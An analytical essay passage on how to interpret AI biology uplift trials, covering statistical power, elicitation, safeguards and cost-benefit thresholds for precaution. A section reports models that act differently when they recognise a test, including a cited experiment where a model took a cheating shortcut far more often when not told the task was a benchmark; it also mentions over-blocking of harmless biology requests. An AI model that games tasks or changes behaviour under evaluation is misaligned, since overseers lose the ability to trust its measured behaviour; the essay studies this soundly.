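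Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The steps aren't independent, because the same people are counted at each one and anyone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones. If they were independent coin tosses, the result would exceed 4 sigma. The team's analysis allows for this dependence and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The highest probability is equivalent to about 1.8 sigma.

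The estimate for a typical task pools all the data, and the upper end of its range is, by coincidence, also 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate is a reasonable summary of the evidence, which favours a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% with one. The number of people needed in each group is

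n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. A difference of 1.96 sigma is significant at the usual 95% level, and the extra 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching that level. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 people per group. With 77 per group, a trial would detect this doubling 22% of the time, or at most about a third with a one-sided test like Active Site's.

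Active Site had assumed much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

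A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against effects that the trial would probably have missed. The upper end of the interval for Active Site's main result is 2.62, so the result is compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. That figure is partly due to luck, because it would have been about 3 if the two groups had succeeded at the same rate.

The eight-person pilot could hardly have detected even a large benefit, so it sets no useful limit on how much the model helps novices. Similarly, ALMA's upper limit on phosphine did not cover the clouds, where its observations could hardly have detected the gas.

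A trial done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much clearer effect. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the success rates is about 3.4. The odds ratio for Active Site's main outcome is 0.78, and the two odds ratios differ by about 2.3 sigma. The difference between the computer and laboratory results is therefore probably real, though the tasks also differed. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of specialists on written questions in their own fields.

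### Trials with newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe trials with newer models, but those trials mainly tested trained biologists on written plans instead of novices in a laboratory.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. None of these was close to the threshold Anthropic had set for notable ability, an average below 1.8. The groups had 12, 10 and 10 members, and the internet-only control group had 6. Participants using the newer Opus did worse than those using the older one, which suggests that chance or the conditions of the trial mattered as much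 as the model. For example, the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes results from the latest system card. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without Claude Mythos 5.2. These are participants' opinions, not a comparison with a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

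Anthropic's conclusion has changed little since 2025. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for helping people with basic training. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does, and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September (*System Card*, 2026). Both reports conclude that neither model reaches the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon and whether a model can replace scarce experts.

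### When people use the model badly

A trial measures what its participants get out of a model, which may be less than the model can provide. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. Suppose that a share u of the group uses the model well and that it multiplies their chance of success by R, while the others gain nothing. The measured ratio is then

1 + u(R − 1).

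If half the AI group in the Active Site trial used the models well, the upper limit of 2.62 for the whole group would mean an upper limit of 4.2 for that half.

Nobody knows the real value of u. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image to them. The models often gave wrong answers on one technical task, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

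Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users were more successful at the task that most people completed. More use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is too wide to tell whether heavier users did better or worse. Heavy use may also not reflect skilled use, since someone who is stuck may ask more questions.

Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview included a better check of how much help participants got from the model. In five extra runs, the model worked as an agent with more tools and no human participant, and averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people using the model. The participants had apparently got most of what the model could provide on that task, but they were trained biologists, and novices might not do as well. A trial could directly measure how much help is lost through poor prompting by adding a third group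 in which an experienced AI user writes the prompts, much as an injection test measures signal loss by adding a line of known strength to the data.

Refusals can also lower a result, so Anthropic usually runs these trials on a version of the model with its harmlessness training removed. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

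### Models that recognise a test

A null result may also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This error would be systematic, so repeating the trial would not reveal it.

Anthropic checks whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by examining its internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures from the November 2026 system card.

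| Model | Share of transcripts in which test recognition affected a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card hardly says how the recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. An outside experiment suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, a task that it could cheat on. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

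Both sets of figures concern behaviour, not help with biology. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test will look more honest than it is. In an uplift trial, a model that gave less help when it recognised the test would make the measured uplift too low. Neither source shows that this has happened. It seems less likely in a trial like Active Site's, where models answered weeks of questions from people doing real work, than in a set of standard test questions. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

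### Acting on weak evidence

A result too weak for a scientific discovery can still justify a precaution. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that an effect is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting as if the effect is real has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(F + M).

If a model had a 5% probability of being dangerous beforehand, a result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not raises that probability to about 14%. This is enough to act on if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the formula then sets the threshold for acting at 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%, and the same evidence is far too weak.

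The Venus claim was closer to the second case, because announcing a gas that isn't there can send many researchers, or even a spacecraft, in search of it, while astronomers who miss a real line can look again. With a dangerous model, a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards, which the developer can later remove, but a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. The ratio of nine is just an example, and people who agree about a trial can still disagree about the decision because they weigh the two errors differently.

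This reasoning can make safeguards almost impossible to remove. No trial can bring p down to zero, so if M is large enough, the developer can always say it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic's recent practice partly supports this objection. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as passing the threshold partly because it is more capable than earlier models, which Anthropic had also treated this way as a precaution. It says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Mythos 5.1 did not reach the higher threshold, but the company restricted some advanced biology research anyway. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the higher threshold either, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have counted as reaching it.

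The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% because the safeguards were catching too many harmless ones.

In 2025 Anthropic replied that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. The same rule cleared Sonnet 4, so it doesn't always lead to more safeguards. Developers can also reduce F without waiting for better evidence, by blocking less or making exceptions. Anthropic lets biomedical research organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions than Fable. The case for caution has also become stronger, because Mythos 5.1 exceeded the company's marks for notable ability on some automated biology tests, though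 those tests measure the model's own performance rather than how much it helps a novice.

A developer could make its safeguards falsifiable by stating in advance what result would lead it to remove them. Suppose the rule is that the upper limit on uplift must be below 2.8. If novices succeed 6.6% of the time without AI and the model makes no difference, a trial would need about 210 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting the rule, nearly three times as many as Active Site had. Results can also be out of date when they are published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models that the trial had not tested.
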